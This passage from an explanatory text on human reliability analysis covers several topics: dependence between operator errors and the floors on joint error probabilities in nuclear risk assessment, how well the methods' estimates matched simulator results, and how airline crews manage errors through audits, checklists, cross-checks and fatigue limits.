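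In the valve example, a checker at high dependence leaves a 0.00165 chance that the valve stays wrong. Suppose someone later starts a pump and reads the flow, and would normally overlook the sign of a closed valve with probability 0.1. The flow reading is new evidence, so low dependence seems reasonable. This raises the 0.1 to 0.145, and the chance that the error remains uncaught falls to 0.00165 × 0.145 = 0.00024. A second checker looking at the valve instead, again with high dependence, would lower it only to 0.0009, and halving the operator's original error rate would lower it only to 0.0008.

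Recovery factors often matter more than the first error rate. The tabulated value of 0.003 could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, which would change the final probability by the same factor. Adding or removing the flow reading changes the final probability about sevenfold, and treating both checks as independent when they are highly dependent makes it 30 times too low.

SPAR-H has a rule to account for the diminishing returns of adding checkers. If a second checker's failure is the third error in the sequence, the analyst assumes at least moderate dependence, and for a fourth error, at least high dependence. With an independent first checker and two more who would each miss 10% of errors on their own, the chance of a wrong valve is 0.00004 under this rule, compared with 0.000003 if all were independent. Whaley and Kelly found analysts applying the rule to any third or fourth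 error in an accident sequence. They say it should cover only people checking the same piece of work over the operator's shoulder.

Some errors have effects that lead people to notice them. Swain and Guttmann describe a technician who sets up test equipment and then uses it to calibrate three safety instruments in turn. The set-up has a 0.01 chance of being wrong, which would throw off all three instruments. The technician adjusts the first without suspicion. When the second also seems to need adjusting, the technician becomes suspicious and rechecks the set-up nine times out of ten. A technician who is still not suspicious will not question the third instrument either, so the chance of getting all three wrong is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

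A refined estimate assumes that half of the set-up mistakes would be large. A competent technician would notice most large mistakes at the first instrument and nearly all the rest at the second, so one in a thousand would go unnoticed. This roughly halves the chance of three wrong instruments, to 0.0005. If the three calibration errors were independent, each with a probability of 0.01, the chance of all three would be one in a million. The shared set-up therefore makes the triple failure hundreds of times more likely, even though the technician has a good chance of catching the mistake.

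Inspections lose some of their value when people repeat them. Swain and Guttmann say that control-room operators scan the displays most actively during their first check. After that, the chance of noticing an abnormal reading that sets off no alarm declines rapidly and then levels off, because operators tire and come to expect normal readings. Ten independent inspections, each with a 50% chance of finding a wrongly set valve, would all miss it about one time in 1,000, but ten rounds by the same person, who has walked past the valve every day, would miss it more often.

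Alarms can justify a lower level of dependence, but only if people believe them. Whaley and Kelly describe a shut-down reactor where an open relief valve let out about 2,000 gallons of coolant before the operators stopped the leak, within 17 minutes. The NRC's analysts asked what would have happened if the operators had failed to recognise the leak, which would have left them 70 minutes to inject water. Whaley and Kelly argue for zero dependence here, because the falling level would have disturbed the cooling pumps and set off alarms, forcing the operators to reconsider.

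That is a strong assumption. They acknowledge that new information does not help if operators explain it away. At Three Mile Island, the operators held back water because they thought the reactor did not need it. If even one crew in twenty explained the alarms away, the chance of failing to inject water would be at least 5%.

### Floors

Multiplying several small probabilities quickly gives a tiny number. Swain and Guttmann advised analysts to reconsider the level of dependence whenever the joint probability came out very low. In the NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, Kolaczkowski, Forester and colleagues (2005) suggested that the combined probability of all the human failures in an accident sequence should not fall below about 0.00001 without a justification. They argued that it is hard to rule out other causes that could defeat several actions at once,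 such as an operator's heart attack. Under this floor, the three independent checkers in the valve example would no longer bring the probability down to 0.000003.

Some later guidance lowered the floor to 0.000001. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, say neither value has a particular technical basis. They think the NRC may have meant the figure to prompt analysts to look for overlooked dependence, but many treated it as an absolute limit.

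They give three reasons for a floor on the estimated probability. Risk assessment software discards combinations of failures with probabilities below a cut-off, so an estimate that is too low can remove an important accident sequence before any reviewer sees it. The quality of dependence analysis also varies widely across the industry. And no method covers everything that can affect a whole crew, such as illness, poor maintenance or a weak safety culture. They also cite a review of 35 operating events, most of which involved between 6 and 12 small failures, none significant alone.

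But a floor can distort the total. Suppose two accident sequences each involve three human errors, and the analyst raises each joint probability to 0.00001 to allow for a heart attack. The software adds the two and gets 0.00002. But a single heart attack would cause both, so the right total is 0.00001. A floor also gives the same value to a sequence with two chances to recover and one with five, which hides the benefit of the extra chances. And it doesn't show the plant what to improve.

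Presley and colleagues, working with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US electricity industry's research body, recommend keeping the floor out of the main calculation. The analyst first makes a best estimate without the floor, then repeats the calculation with it. If the decision stays the same, no further analysis is needed. If it changes, the analyst examines the sequences responsible and describes how the plant's procedures, staffing and alarms would keep one cause from making every action fail. This seems the better use of a number with so little evidence behind it, because it shows whether the decision depends on the floor. The method requires a decision-maker who will act on the second result.

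### From levels to causes: IDHEAS-DEP

The NRC has since developed another way to estimate dependence, which does not use THERP's five levels. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) ask how the first failure changes the situation in which people attempt the second action. It may leave them with less time or a harder task, reinforce a wrong idea of what is happening, or use up staff and equipment.

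The analyst first asks whether the two actions share a function or system, a procedure, a location or the same people, or are close in time. If none of these applies, the actions are independent. Dependence is complete if both actions use the same procedure, a fault in that procedure probably caused the first failure, and nobody has a chance to put it right in between. In other cases the analyst goes through a list of specific effects, crosses out those that would not occur, and gives each of the rest a value d from a table:

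probability of the second failure, given the first = 1 − (1 − N) × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × ...

With only one effect, this is algebraically the same as the THERP formula, but each d now has a stated cause. For example, a biased view of the situation shared by the crew adds 0.05, and a completely wrong shared view adds 0.3. Having less than twice the time the action needs adds 0.1, and having more than four times the time it needs adds nothing.

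Kichline and colleagues wrote the guidance for larger actions than checking a valve, but a valve check shows how the arithmetic works. Suppose the operator's mistake leaves the checker with a biased view of the plant and only 15 minutes for a 10-minute check. The chance of missing the error is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.23, which is THERP's moderate level. The calculation also shows that giving the checker 45 minutes would lower the chance to 0.145, which an analyst could not tell from the label "moderate" alone.

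For a more precise answer, the analyst can recalculate the probability of the second error with the changed conditions entered as performance shaping factors. The values of d come from the NRC's method for estimating single errors, not from counts of paired failures like those Yang and Park are collecting, so they depend on how well that method describes people's response to bad conditions.

In IDHEAS-DEP, if people succeed at a related action between two failures, the analyst treats the dependence as broken, because the success suggests that they have not lost track of the situation. A success does not otherwise lower the probability of later errors. The method also doesn't count conditions that existed before the first failure as a source of dependence. If a confusing label misleads both the operator and the checker, the analyst has to raise each one's error probability separately, which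 is possible only if the analyst knows about the label.

The guidance is a research document and does not bind plant operators. The NRC's notice, *Research Information Letter Report* (2025), invited public comments on it until 26 January 2026. In the industry's alternative method, analysts look for credible mechanisms that could make a group of actions fail together. EPRI (2026) reports that it published this method in November 2025 and that reviewers examined it in March 2026.

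In IDHEAS-DEP, Kichline and colleagues say that the two failures may not be independent even when an analyst has ruled out every listed effect, and that any minimum joint probability, or floor, still applies. They leave it to other guidance to say how analysts should apply that floor.

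## How accurate have its predictions been?

To test a human reliability analysis, researchers need tasks with known error rates and analysts who haven't seen those rates. The errors that matter most in a reactor are too rare to count, so researchers have either used existing counts of more common errors or made simulated accidents hard enough that some crews would fail.

### Errors that someone had counted

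In a study published in 1997, Barry Kirwan and colleagues took 30 errors from a database of human performance. For all but one, the recorded rate came from observations in plants or simulators. The researchers gave 30 experienced analysts two days each to estimate the rates. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, another method from the British nuclear industry.

*Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) reports that, on average, 72% of analysts' estimates came within a factor of 10 of the recorded error rate. The share was at least 60% for every analyst and 87% for the most accurate, according to *Estimating the impact of label design* (Aceves-Gonzalez, Caro-Rojas and colleagues, 2024). For 23 of the 30 analysts, the estimates had a statistically significant positive correlation with the recorded rates.

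A factor of 10 is a wide margin. If the real rate is 0.01, any estimate from 0.001 to 0.1 falls within it, yet more than a quarter of the estimates fell outside even that margin. If the estimates were scattered evenly around the true values in the lognormal distribution that the THERP handbook assumes, about 55% of them would fall within a factor of 5, the accuracy Swain claimed for Sandia's studies, and about 39% within a factor of 3. The handbook's usual error factor of 3 implies that 90% should fall within a factor of 3.

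The errors differed by method. Analysts using HEART chose different generic descriptions for the same task, and those using THERP and JHEDI divided tasks differently from one another. THERP analysts had trouble with diagnosis and with tasks at displays and controls, while HEART analysts had trouble with slips and deliberate rule-breaking. Analysts were also poor at judging which of their estimates were accurate, and were overconfident about as often as they were underconfident.

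Kirwan's tasks suited the methods because they were mostly routine jobs like those in maintenance, and he left out work that requires reasoning through an unfamiliar problem. Maguire, who worked in aviation, later applied HEART to landing, hovering and transit flight, and its predictions came within a factor of 10 of rates from US Army accident records. But he had to adjust those rates for unreported errors, so they were partly estimates too.

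### Crews in a simulator

A harder test used the full-scale research simulator of a nuclear control room at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. In *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), the NRC and its partners describe how 14 licensed crews worked through four simulated accidents while 13 teams of analysts predicted the crews' chances of failing at 15 defined actions. The crews didn't know in advance what would happen, and the staff who assessed their performance had not seen the predictions.

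Two of the accidents began with a burst tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water leak out of the reactor's cooling system. In the harder version, the radiation readings that normally show operators which generator is leaking also failed, and half of the crews did not identify and isolate the leaking generator. The table compares some results from these two accidents with the estimates of a team using ASEP, a shortened version of THERP.

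| Action | Crews that failed | Estimated probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The hardest action in the study of the burst tube | All | 0.025 |
| Lowering reactor pressure, harder version | 2 of 14 | 0.025 |
| Lowering reactor pressure, simple version | 1 of 14 | 0.004 |

The team gave the same estimate to an action that every crew failed and one that 12 of 14 crews completed. Another team, using ASEP with THERP, estimated a 0.02 chance of failing to isolate the leaking generator, but half of the crews failed. Both teams had assumed that diagnosis ended once the operators opened the right emergency procedure. In the simulator, crews kept interpreting readings and making decisions as they worked through the steps.

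The methods often underestimated the failure probabilities of the hardest actions. Many teams also ranked the actions in the wrong order of difficulty, and some gave very easy and very hard actions probabilities less than a factor of 10 apart. No method was consistently better than the rest, and none gave estimates that were consistently too high or too low. An estimate from one of these methods therefore can't be assumed to be an upper limit on a failure rate. Analysts often use a simple method such as ASEP or SPAR-H for a first pass because they believe it tends to overestimate failure rates, but the NRC found no evidence that it does.

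The study provided little evidence about the accuracy of the estimates for the easier actions. When none of 14 crews fails, the 90% range for the true failure probability runs from 0.0001 to 0.13, which includes nearly any reasonable estimate. Failures on the hard actions are much better evidence, so the finding that analysts underestimated the probability of failure on those actions is more secure.

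The other two accidents tested how the teams treated dependence. The steam generators lost their water supply, and the crews had to cool the reactor directly by releasing steam and injecting water. In the harder version, faulty level readings hid the signal to start, and seven of ten crews started too late to meet the study's first deadline. Most teams used THERP's dependence model and predicted that these crews would probably miss the next deadline too, but all seven met it. By then the plant's condition had changed and the crews had new information, which mattered more than having the same people follow the same procedure.

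The analyses' written descriptions were more accurate than their probabilities. Analysis teams that described, step by step, how a crew might come to fail often predicted what crews did, but their probabilities were no closer to the results than those of other teams.

### When analysts disagree

With one exception, each method at Halden had only one team, so nobody could tell whether a bad estimate came from the method or from the people using it. An exercise run by the European Commission's research centre at Ispra, Italy, in the 1980s had already shown how much estimates depend on who makes them. At first, the fifteen teams broke the work down so differently that their results could not be compared. The organizers then gave them the same two errors to analyse, and finally one precisely defined error, leaving only its probability to estimate. The estimates still differed considerably. Teams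 using THERP looked up the same error in different tables, or in different rows of the same table.

Boring and colleagues note that THERP analysts still agreed with one another more than users of the other methods did. The most detailed analyses tended to miss the most important errors, perhaps because those errors got lost among the rest. The organizers had no data on real performance, so the exercise could not show which team was most accurate.

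*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a later American study in which nine teams predicted how four crews would perform in the training simulator at the crews' own plant. At least two teams used each of the main methods. The teams could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the instructors. For most actions, predictions from teams using the same method were within about a factor of 10 of each other. SPAR-H's results were less consistent than those of the other methods.

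The teams ranked the actions by difficulty better than the Halden teams had, and most got the order right except for the two hardest. Many again underestimated the difficulty of the hardest action, which all four crews failed. They agreed on which action was easiest but gave it very different failure probabilities, which suggests that analysts have no shared view of how often people fail in good conditions. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since several analysts had taken part in the Halden study and most knew its results. The sample was also very small. None of the three crews failed the easiest action, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level.

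Liao and colleagues traced most of the disagreement between analysts using the same method to choices that its guidance left open. Analysts differed over which procedure steps to include when estimating how much time a crew had, whether to allow for the chance that someone would catch an error, and how far to trust what instructors told them. In methods that tie the error probability closely to the time available, a small difference in the estimated time can change the result substantially.

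### A thinking operator

These results support an old complaint that HRA treats an operator as a component. In *Human Reliability Analysis*, Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009) argue that people, unlike pumps, respond to the system around them. If engineers make one part of a plant safer, operators may take less care with it. Two people who are supposed to check each other's work may each assume that the other has done it. Adhikari and colleagues also object to the word "error", because an action that looks mistaken afterwards may have been reasonable given what the operator knew.

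Performance shaping factors and dependence levels capture some of this, but they only adjust an error probability that the analyst has already chosen for the action. Later methods start from the situation. In the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), which Erik Hollnagel published in 1998, the analyst assesses how much control people have over what they are doing by rating nine conditions, including the time available, the number of goals people are pursuing at once and how well the crew works together. The analyst then counts the conditions that help and those that hinder to place the situation in one of four control modes, each with its own range of error probabilities.

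| Control mode | How people choose what to do next | Range of error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | They plan ahead with wider goals in mind | 0.000005 to 0.01 |
| Tactical | They follow a known procedure | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Opportunistic | They react to whatever stands out | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Scrambled | They act almost at random, as in a panic | 0.1 to 1 |

The ranges reflect the uncertainty, but the one for strategic control spans a factor of 2,000, which is too wide for most decisions. Hollnagel's fuller version of the method gives narrower estimates by using a table of nominal probabilities for particular kinds of failure.

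A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA), which the NRC developed, deals with the possibility that most of the risk comes from a few bad situations. Its analysts look for error-forcing contexts, in which plant conditions and other circumstances make a particular error likely even for a competent crew. They then add up the contributions:

probability of error = sum over contexts of (probability of the context × probability of the error in that context)

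Suppose crews fail to isolate a leaking steam generator once in 1,000 accidents when their instruments work. If the radiation readings fail in one accident in 100, and half of the crews then fail, as at Halden, those accidents add 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the overall probability of failure, five times as much as all the ordinary accidents together. The total is about 0.006, but an analyst who considered only the typical accident would estimate 0.001.

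This better explains why good operators fail, and at Halden ATHEANA produced some of the richest descriptions of possible failures. But experts still have to estimate both probabilities for each context, and they can count only the contexts they think of. The NRC found that it was hard to trace how the experts got from the description to the number, and that a second group might reach a different number.

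### Judgement and thin data

Nearly every method relies on expert judgement, either to set the tabulated values or to rate the conditions. Practitioners answer that judgement is acceptable if others can see and challenge it. SPAR-H partly meets this standard because anyone can repeat its multiplication, though a reader may not be able to tell why the analyst rated a task as highly complex. Liao and colleagues recommend that analysts also compare their estimates to check that the hardest actions have the highest error probabilities. One of the SPAR-H teams in the American study evidently did not, because its numbers did not match the differences in difficulty it had described in words. This check catches inconsistent estimates, but it does not reveal whether an analyst has misunderstood the whole accident.

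Better judgement cannot make up for missing data. The tables in use are mostly old, and ONR's *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), a review for Britain's nuclear regulator, warns that methods devised before control rooms had computer screens can perform poorly when operators use screens. The review judged that methods able to deal with errors of thinking were not yet fully developed, so it recommended that regulators give more weight to evidence that designers had looked for likely errors and removed them.

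Simulators are the main source of new data. *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (Bye, 2018) describes how Halden's experiments have been used to test methods and to teach analysts how conditions affect crews. The NRC also set up a database called SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application), in which instructors record how crews perform in their required simulator training. For each part of an exercise, they note what the crew had to do, the conditions, and whether the performance was satisfactory. Researchers can therefore count opportunities for error as well as errors, which accident reports rarely allow. However, crews in training expect something to go wrong, and performance that an instructor rates unsatisfactory may not have harmed a real plant.

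The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA (the Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment), tries to answer several of the criticisms at once. The analyst asks how the crew could fail at each of five functions: detecting information, understanding it, deciding, acting, and coordinating between teams. The error probabilities and the weights for 20 performance-influencing factors draw on the NRC's compilation of findings from research and simulators. The analyst works out separately the chance that time runs out (Pt) and the chance that the crew errs even with enough time (Pc):

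human error probability = 1 − (1 − Pt) × (1 − Pc)

Most of the factors add instead of multiplying, because the research the NRC reviewed suggested that bad conditions combine roughly that way. In the SPAR-H example, the three bad conditions have multipliers of 2, 5 and 5. Adding the increases gives a combined effect of 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10, whereas multiplying gives 50.

IDHEAS-ECA gives analysts a fuller list of ways crews can fail than THERP does, and makes it easier to trace an estimate back to its evidence. It was not available in time for the Halden and American comparisons, so those studies cannot show whether its estimates are any closer to what crews do. Analysts still have to decide which conditions apply and how the accident would look from the control room, and the worst estimates at Halden came from misjudging these things.

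### Ranking and absolute estimates

Supporters of HRA often defend it more narrowly, as a way to compare risks. A plant manager may need to know only which of 50 actions most needs attention, or which of two designs is safer, not whether a crew will fail once in 100 accidents or once in 1,000. If an analyst's estimates are all ten times too low, their order and the ratios between them are still right. Adhikari and colleagues call this use of HRA formative, and its use to calculate a total risk summative. They argue that HRA probably has its greatest effect in the formative role, where even a rough ranking helps people improve a system and how they manage it.

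Inaccurate estimates can rank actions reliably only if the errors are similar across actions. An analyst who overrates stress throughout will inflate every estimate but preserve the ranking. But the Halden teams that left out diagnosis made much larger errors on the hard actions than on the easy ones, so their estimates for the two were closer together than they should have been.

In an experiment by Zimolong, the predictions went wrong in the opposite way. Forty-eight people did a simulated manufacturing job under 12 sets of conditions and failed at an overall rate of 0.029. The rate predicted with THERP was 0.016 or 0.024, depending on the multiplier, and the rate predicted with a method based on judges' ratings was 0.037. But the judges' ranking of the 12 conditions by difficulty matched the real order only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match). They expected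 workload to matter most, but motivation and the amount of information to handle mattered more. The judges were not HRA experts, so trained analysts might have done better.

Comparing two designs for the same task is safer, as it was with Bell and Swain's redesigned displays. Aceves-Gonzalez and colleagues asked eight experienced nurses to apply a version of HEART to the task of giving an intravenous drug in a busy neonatal unit. Replacing look-alike labels with clearer ones cut the estimated error probability by more than 40%. Two teams using the same method can easily differ by more than that, but here the same nurses rated both labels for the same task and shift. The comparison still depends on the nurses' ratings of how much each label would contribute to errors, and nobody counted actual errors.

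## How do flight crews and control-room teams stay reliable on long tasks?

Airlines count actual errors through the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), in which trained observers sit behind the pilots on ordinary flights and record each error, how the crew responded and what resulted. The FAA's *AC 120-90* (2006) treats two protections as fundamental to these audits: confidentiality and a promise not to penalise pilots for what observers see. Merritt and Klinect (2006) write in *Defensive Flying for Pilots* that without such guarantees, crews would be on their best behaviour and the audit would uncover nothing new.

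The audits make it possible to test the popular explanation that professional crews are reliable mainly because they catch their errors, and less because they make few.

### Errors on ordinary flights

Merritt and Klinect draw on 4,532 flights by 25 airlines between 2002 and 2006. Crews made at least one observable error on about 80% of these flights, and the average was three. They failed to notice, or did nothing about, roughly 45% of the errors. A quarter of all errors had consequences, with 6% leading to another error and 19% putting the aircraft in an "undesired aircraft state", such as a wrong altitude, an unstable approach or a wrongly set system. About a third of flights had at least one undesired state.

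Ben Berman, an airline pilot, counted more strictly. He rode on 60 flights at three airlines and noted every departure from company procedure, however small. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, report 899 such departures. They call them "deviations" because some were sensible, as when a pilot answers a controller first and makes a routine callout late. The table compares their results with three other sets of observations. Dismukes and Berman also report the figures in the first row, and *The NOTECHS+*, a paper on rating crews' teamwork and judgement, summarises those in the second.

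| Where observers watched | Flights | Errors per flight | Errors the crew caught | Errors without consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three airlines, 1990s | 314 | 1.8 | 36% | 85% |
| One South-East Asian airline | 323 | 1.6 | Just over half noticed, under a quarter managed efficiently | Not given |
| 25 airlines, 2002–2006 | 4,532 | 3.0 | At most 55% | 75% |
| Three airlines, every deviation counted | 60 | 15.0 | 18% | 89% (from 31 of the flights) |

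Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated on well under 1% of their opportunities, which is about normal for skilled work. At that rate, fifteen deviations on a flight imply more than 1,500 opportunities. With 1,500 opportunities and an error rate of 1%, the baseline p^N gives a crew about a one in 3.5 million chance of making no deviations, and Berman never saw a crew complete a flight without one.

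The baseline therefore correctly predicts that flawless flights are very rare, but it doesn't account for how much errors cluster. If deviations were independent and averaged 15 per flight, about 95% of flights would have between 8 and 23. The actual range was 1 to 38, and crews that deviated more before takeoff tended to deviate more afterwards. Longer flights did not have more deviations, presumably because extra hours of cruising add few actions.

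p^N goes badly wrong by treating every error as a failed flight. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025. At three errors per flight, that is one fatal accident per 17 million errors or so, even if crew error caused every accident. Swain's F, the chance that an error causes a failure, is therefore tiny in airline flying.

Catching errors explains only part of flight crews' reliability. In the 2002–2006 audits, crews left about 45% of errors alone, yet only 25% of all errors had consequences, so at least a fifth were harmless without any correction. Per million flights, the audits imply about 3 million errors and 570,000 undesired aircraft states, while IATA counts 1.27 accidents of any kind. Undesired states are therefore about five times rarer than errors, and accidents are about 450,000 times rarer than undesired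 states. Crews account for some of that second drop by correcting the aircraft's speed or course. Warning systems, air traffic controllers, long runways and empty sky account for the rest, and the audits can't show how much each contributes. The comparison is rough, since the accident figures come from later years and more airlines, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size.

### Threat and error management

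Threat and error management, the model that grew out of the audits, assumes that crews will make errors. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) trace it to researchers at the University of Texas, who came to think that how crews manage errors matters more than whether errors occur. The model divides the trouble on a flight into stages. It starts with threats from outside the crew, such as a thunderstorm, a controller's late change of runway or a mistake in the loading paperwork, and errors by the crew itself. If the crew mismanages an error, the aircraft may end up in an undesired state, from which the crew can still recover.

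Flights in the 2002–2006 audits faced an average of 4.2 threats, and crews handled about 90% of them without making an error as a result. About 30% of undesired states began with a mismanaged threat. The rest began with an error that no threat had prompted, so anticipating every threat would not have prevented most undesired states.

Merritt and Klinect give the example of a crew that programs an approach to runway 26R instead of 26L. The crew misses the mistake in the cross-check, and the aircraft starts flying towards the wrong runway. Under the model, the pilots should first recover by disconnecting the autopilot and flying to the correct runway by hand, and look for the fault in the flight computer later.

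Continental Airlines tried the model on a large scale. A 1996 audit showed problems with its checklists and no clear guidance on when to abandon an approach. Managers set up committees to address the findings and sent all the pilots on a one-day course. When observers returned in 2000, they found 70% fewer approaches outside the airline's limits for speed, position and descent. This is one of the few large measured effects for these practices, though the airline changed several things at once and had no comparison group.

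### Checklists

Pilots forget steps when they are distracted, tired or busy. Gross describes the checklist as a simple remedy, in which a crew member reads the steps instead of recalling them. In a read-and-do checklist, the pilot reads each item and carries it out before reading the next. This suits emergencies, where few people know the steps by heart. In a challenge-and-response checklist, the pilots first set the controls from memory, in a fixed pattern called a flow. One pilot then reads out each item, and the other looks at the control and says how it is set. The crew therefore gets two chances to set each item correctly, compared with one in read-and-do.

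Human factors researchers had paid little attention to checklists before *Cockpit Checklists*, a field study by Degani and Wiener (1993). They saw crews run several items together, perceive a wrongly set control as correct and, often after an interruption, leave lists unfinished. Some crews skipped the flow, in which they set the controls from memory before running the checklist. They instead set each control as they read its item, so the checklist no longer gave them a second chance to catch errors. Many airlines redesigned their checklists in response to the study. *Human Factors Of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1992), a NASA summary of their earlier work, notes the same problems in nuclear, marine and chemical work.

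The problems continued after the redesign. Of the 194 checklist deviations on Berman's 60 flights, 48 were flows that crews skipped or cut short, 43 were answers given without effectively checking the control, and 42 were items that crews left out or did incorrectly or incompletely. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a captain who answered "Closed" to the question about doors while looking into his flight bag. The aft cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the mistake. Another captain looked straight at a switch and said it was on when it was off.

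In human reliability analysis terms, the flow and the checklist are highly dependent. The same person sets and confirms the control within minutes, remembers setting it, and has seen it in the right position on hundreds of earlier flights. In 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 crashed in Greece, killing all 121 people aboard, after its crew missed a wrongly set pressurisation switch during the flow and again on two checklists. The crew then seem to have mistaken the cabin altitude warning for a different alarm that makes the same sound.

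Deliberate habits make a second check more independent. One pilot pointed at each switch as he answered, which slowed him down and drew his colleague's eyes to the same place. Many pilots turn on a particular light as a reminder when the controller clears them to land, but it works only if they look at it. One pilot had trained himself to check it at 500 feet on every approach.

Interruptions are most harmful between checklist items. The Flight Safety Foundation points out that people automatically turn their attention to speech, so a colleague or a radio call can interrupt a checklist of two or more items. Nothing in the cockpit then marks where the pilot stopped. In *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, Dismukes and Berman (2008) counted 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the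 crew forgot a flight-critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist.

### A second person

On an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors the instruments, makes callouts and challenges mistakes. This cross-check works only if the monitoring pilot looks, recognises that something is wrong and says so.

Captains in the monitoring role caught 27.9% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, but first officers caught only 12.1% of the captains' deviations. Bell and Swain's final estimate of 8% assumed that a second operator catches about half of the first one's errors. The estimate would be about 11% at the captains' rate and about 13% at the first officers' rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to pilots, because they let many trivial deviations pass on purpose.

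Flight crews were much better at catching errors with noticeable results than at catching skipped checks. Crews and controllers together caught 25 of 33 radio coordination failures, where the controller is a third listener, and crews caught 32 of 62 wrongly set systems. But crews caught only one of 113 omitted verifications. When a pilot skips a check, usually neither pilot sees anything happen.

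Pilots also sometimes fail to point out each other's errors. In simulator experiments that Dismukes and Berman cite, captains tended to correct the other pilot with commands, and first officers with hints. First officers were also less likely to speak up when doing so would embarrass the captain. Pilots who stayed silent most often said they had seen the error but thought it too minor to mention. The next most common reason was that they had not seen it.

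The US National Transportation Safety Board found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84% of the major airline accidents that it attributed to crew error over a 12-year period. This figure would be high even if checking worked well on other flights, because an error that a colleague catches seldom becomes an accident.

Airlines adopted crew resource management to get crew members to speak up. It trains pilots to share information, divide the work, question decisions and accept questions. Rogers (2024), in *Learning from aviation….Clinician Resource Management*, traces it to a 1978 crash in Portland, Oregon, in which a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel and ten people died. The captain had not taken in what the other crew members told him, and they had not pressed the point. According to *The evolution of Crew Resource Management training in commercial aviation* (1999), later versions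 of the training present these habits as ways to avoid errors, catch them and limit their effects.

The evidence that the training works is weaker than its reputation suggests. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) reviews 28 evaluations from aviation, medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power. Trainees generally liked the courses, but the effects on learning and behaviour were mixed, and the reviewers could not establish whether safety improved. Fatal accidents are so rare that an airline would have to compare millions of flights to see a difference. Familiarity between colleagues may also matter. Pilots on their first flight or first day together made more deviations than other crews, although in a sample of 60 flights the difference was statistically significant only for the basic tasks of operating the aircraft.

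### Hold points and handovers

A hold point is a step in a job that workers may not go past until a designated person agrees. Under US quality rules for nuclear plants, an inspector may have to witness the work before the next stage begins. If there is an error, this gives someone who did not make it and does not have to finish the job a chance to catch it.

Airlines have a similar rule for landing. If the aircraft is not at the right speed, on the right path and correctly configured by a fixed height, usually 1,000 or 500 feet, the crew must abandon the landing and go around. In the 2002–2006 audits, about 5% of flights had an unstable approach, and crews abandoned only 5% of those approaches. On Berman's flights, nine crews reached the fixed height with an unstable approach, and eight of them carried on and landed, though five had the aircraft stable by 500 feet. The likely difference from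 the nuclear rule is that the decision to stop falls to the people trying to land, who are busy and know that a go-around takes extra time and fuel.

A shift handover lets the incoming crew find what the outgoing crew missed, but information can also be lost in the handover. When the Three Mile Island accident began, two valves that should have let emergency water reach the steam generators were shut, probably since a test two days earlier. Several shifts had failed to notice, and an operator opened the valves about eight minutes into the accident. The NRC afterwards required plants to use checklists at shift changes. In 1988, the night shift on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. The explosion and fire that followed killed 167 people.

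Newcomers are especially useful when a crew has misunderstood the situation. The researcher David Woods studied crews in simulated nuclear emergencies and found that they corrected many of their slips in carrying out actions but not their misdiagnoses, which came to light when someone arrived with a fresh view. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required a shift technical advisor, an engineer who helps the crew assess an emergency without operating the controls.

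### Attention and fatigue

People are bad at watching for rare events, and they soon get worse at it. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial one step per second, and press a key when it occasionally jumped two steps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three. They largely kept up their performance if Mackworth alternated half-hours of watching and rest, or told them after each jump whether they had caught it.

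Pilots rarely get feedback when they stop monitoring. An aircraft responds at once to bad handling, but if a pilot stops watching the autopilot, the aircraft usually still levels off at the right altitude. Berman recorded 67 cases in which pilots were not watching the aircraft, often while the autopilot was turning it or levelling it off. Dismukes and Berman estimate that monitoring pilots missed about a third of the callouts required 1,000 feet before the assigned altitude. Monitoring suffers both when pilots have too little to do and when a heavy workload leads them to drop it and concentrate on flying.

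Lack of sleep makes this worse. In a 1997 experiment by Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid, people who had been awake for 17 hours did as badly on a hand-eye tracking task as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. US rules allow a two-pilot passenger crew eight or nine hours of flying, depending on when their duty starts, and require ten hours of rest beforehand. The flying limit is 13 hours with three pilots and 17 with four, because the pilots can take turns resting on board. US reactor operators may normally work no more than 16 hours in any 24 and 72 in any seven days.

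On the longest flights, no one person does the whole task. Limits on working hours prevent the worst cases of fatigue, but they don't measure whether someone has slept.

### Practice and reports

Routine work does not prepare crews for emergencies. Dismukes and Berman note that a surprisingly large share of major accidents began with a sudden threat, such as wind shear or a false stall warning just after takeoff. They saw no such threat on the 60 flights they observed. Crews practice for emergencies in simulators. US airline captains return to the simulator about every six months, and licensed reactor operators take an operating test every year.

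It is harder to say how far the practice carries over. In one flight simulation study, crews detected and actively managed 63% of their errors, compared with 36% and 18% in the observations of real flights that Dismukes and Berman discuss. Part of the gap comes from different ways of counting, but crews in a simulator also have fewer distractions.

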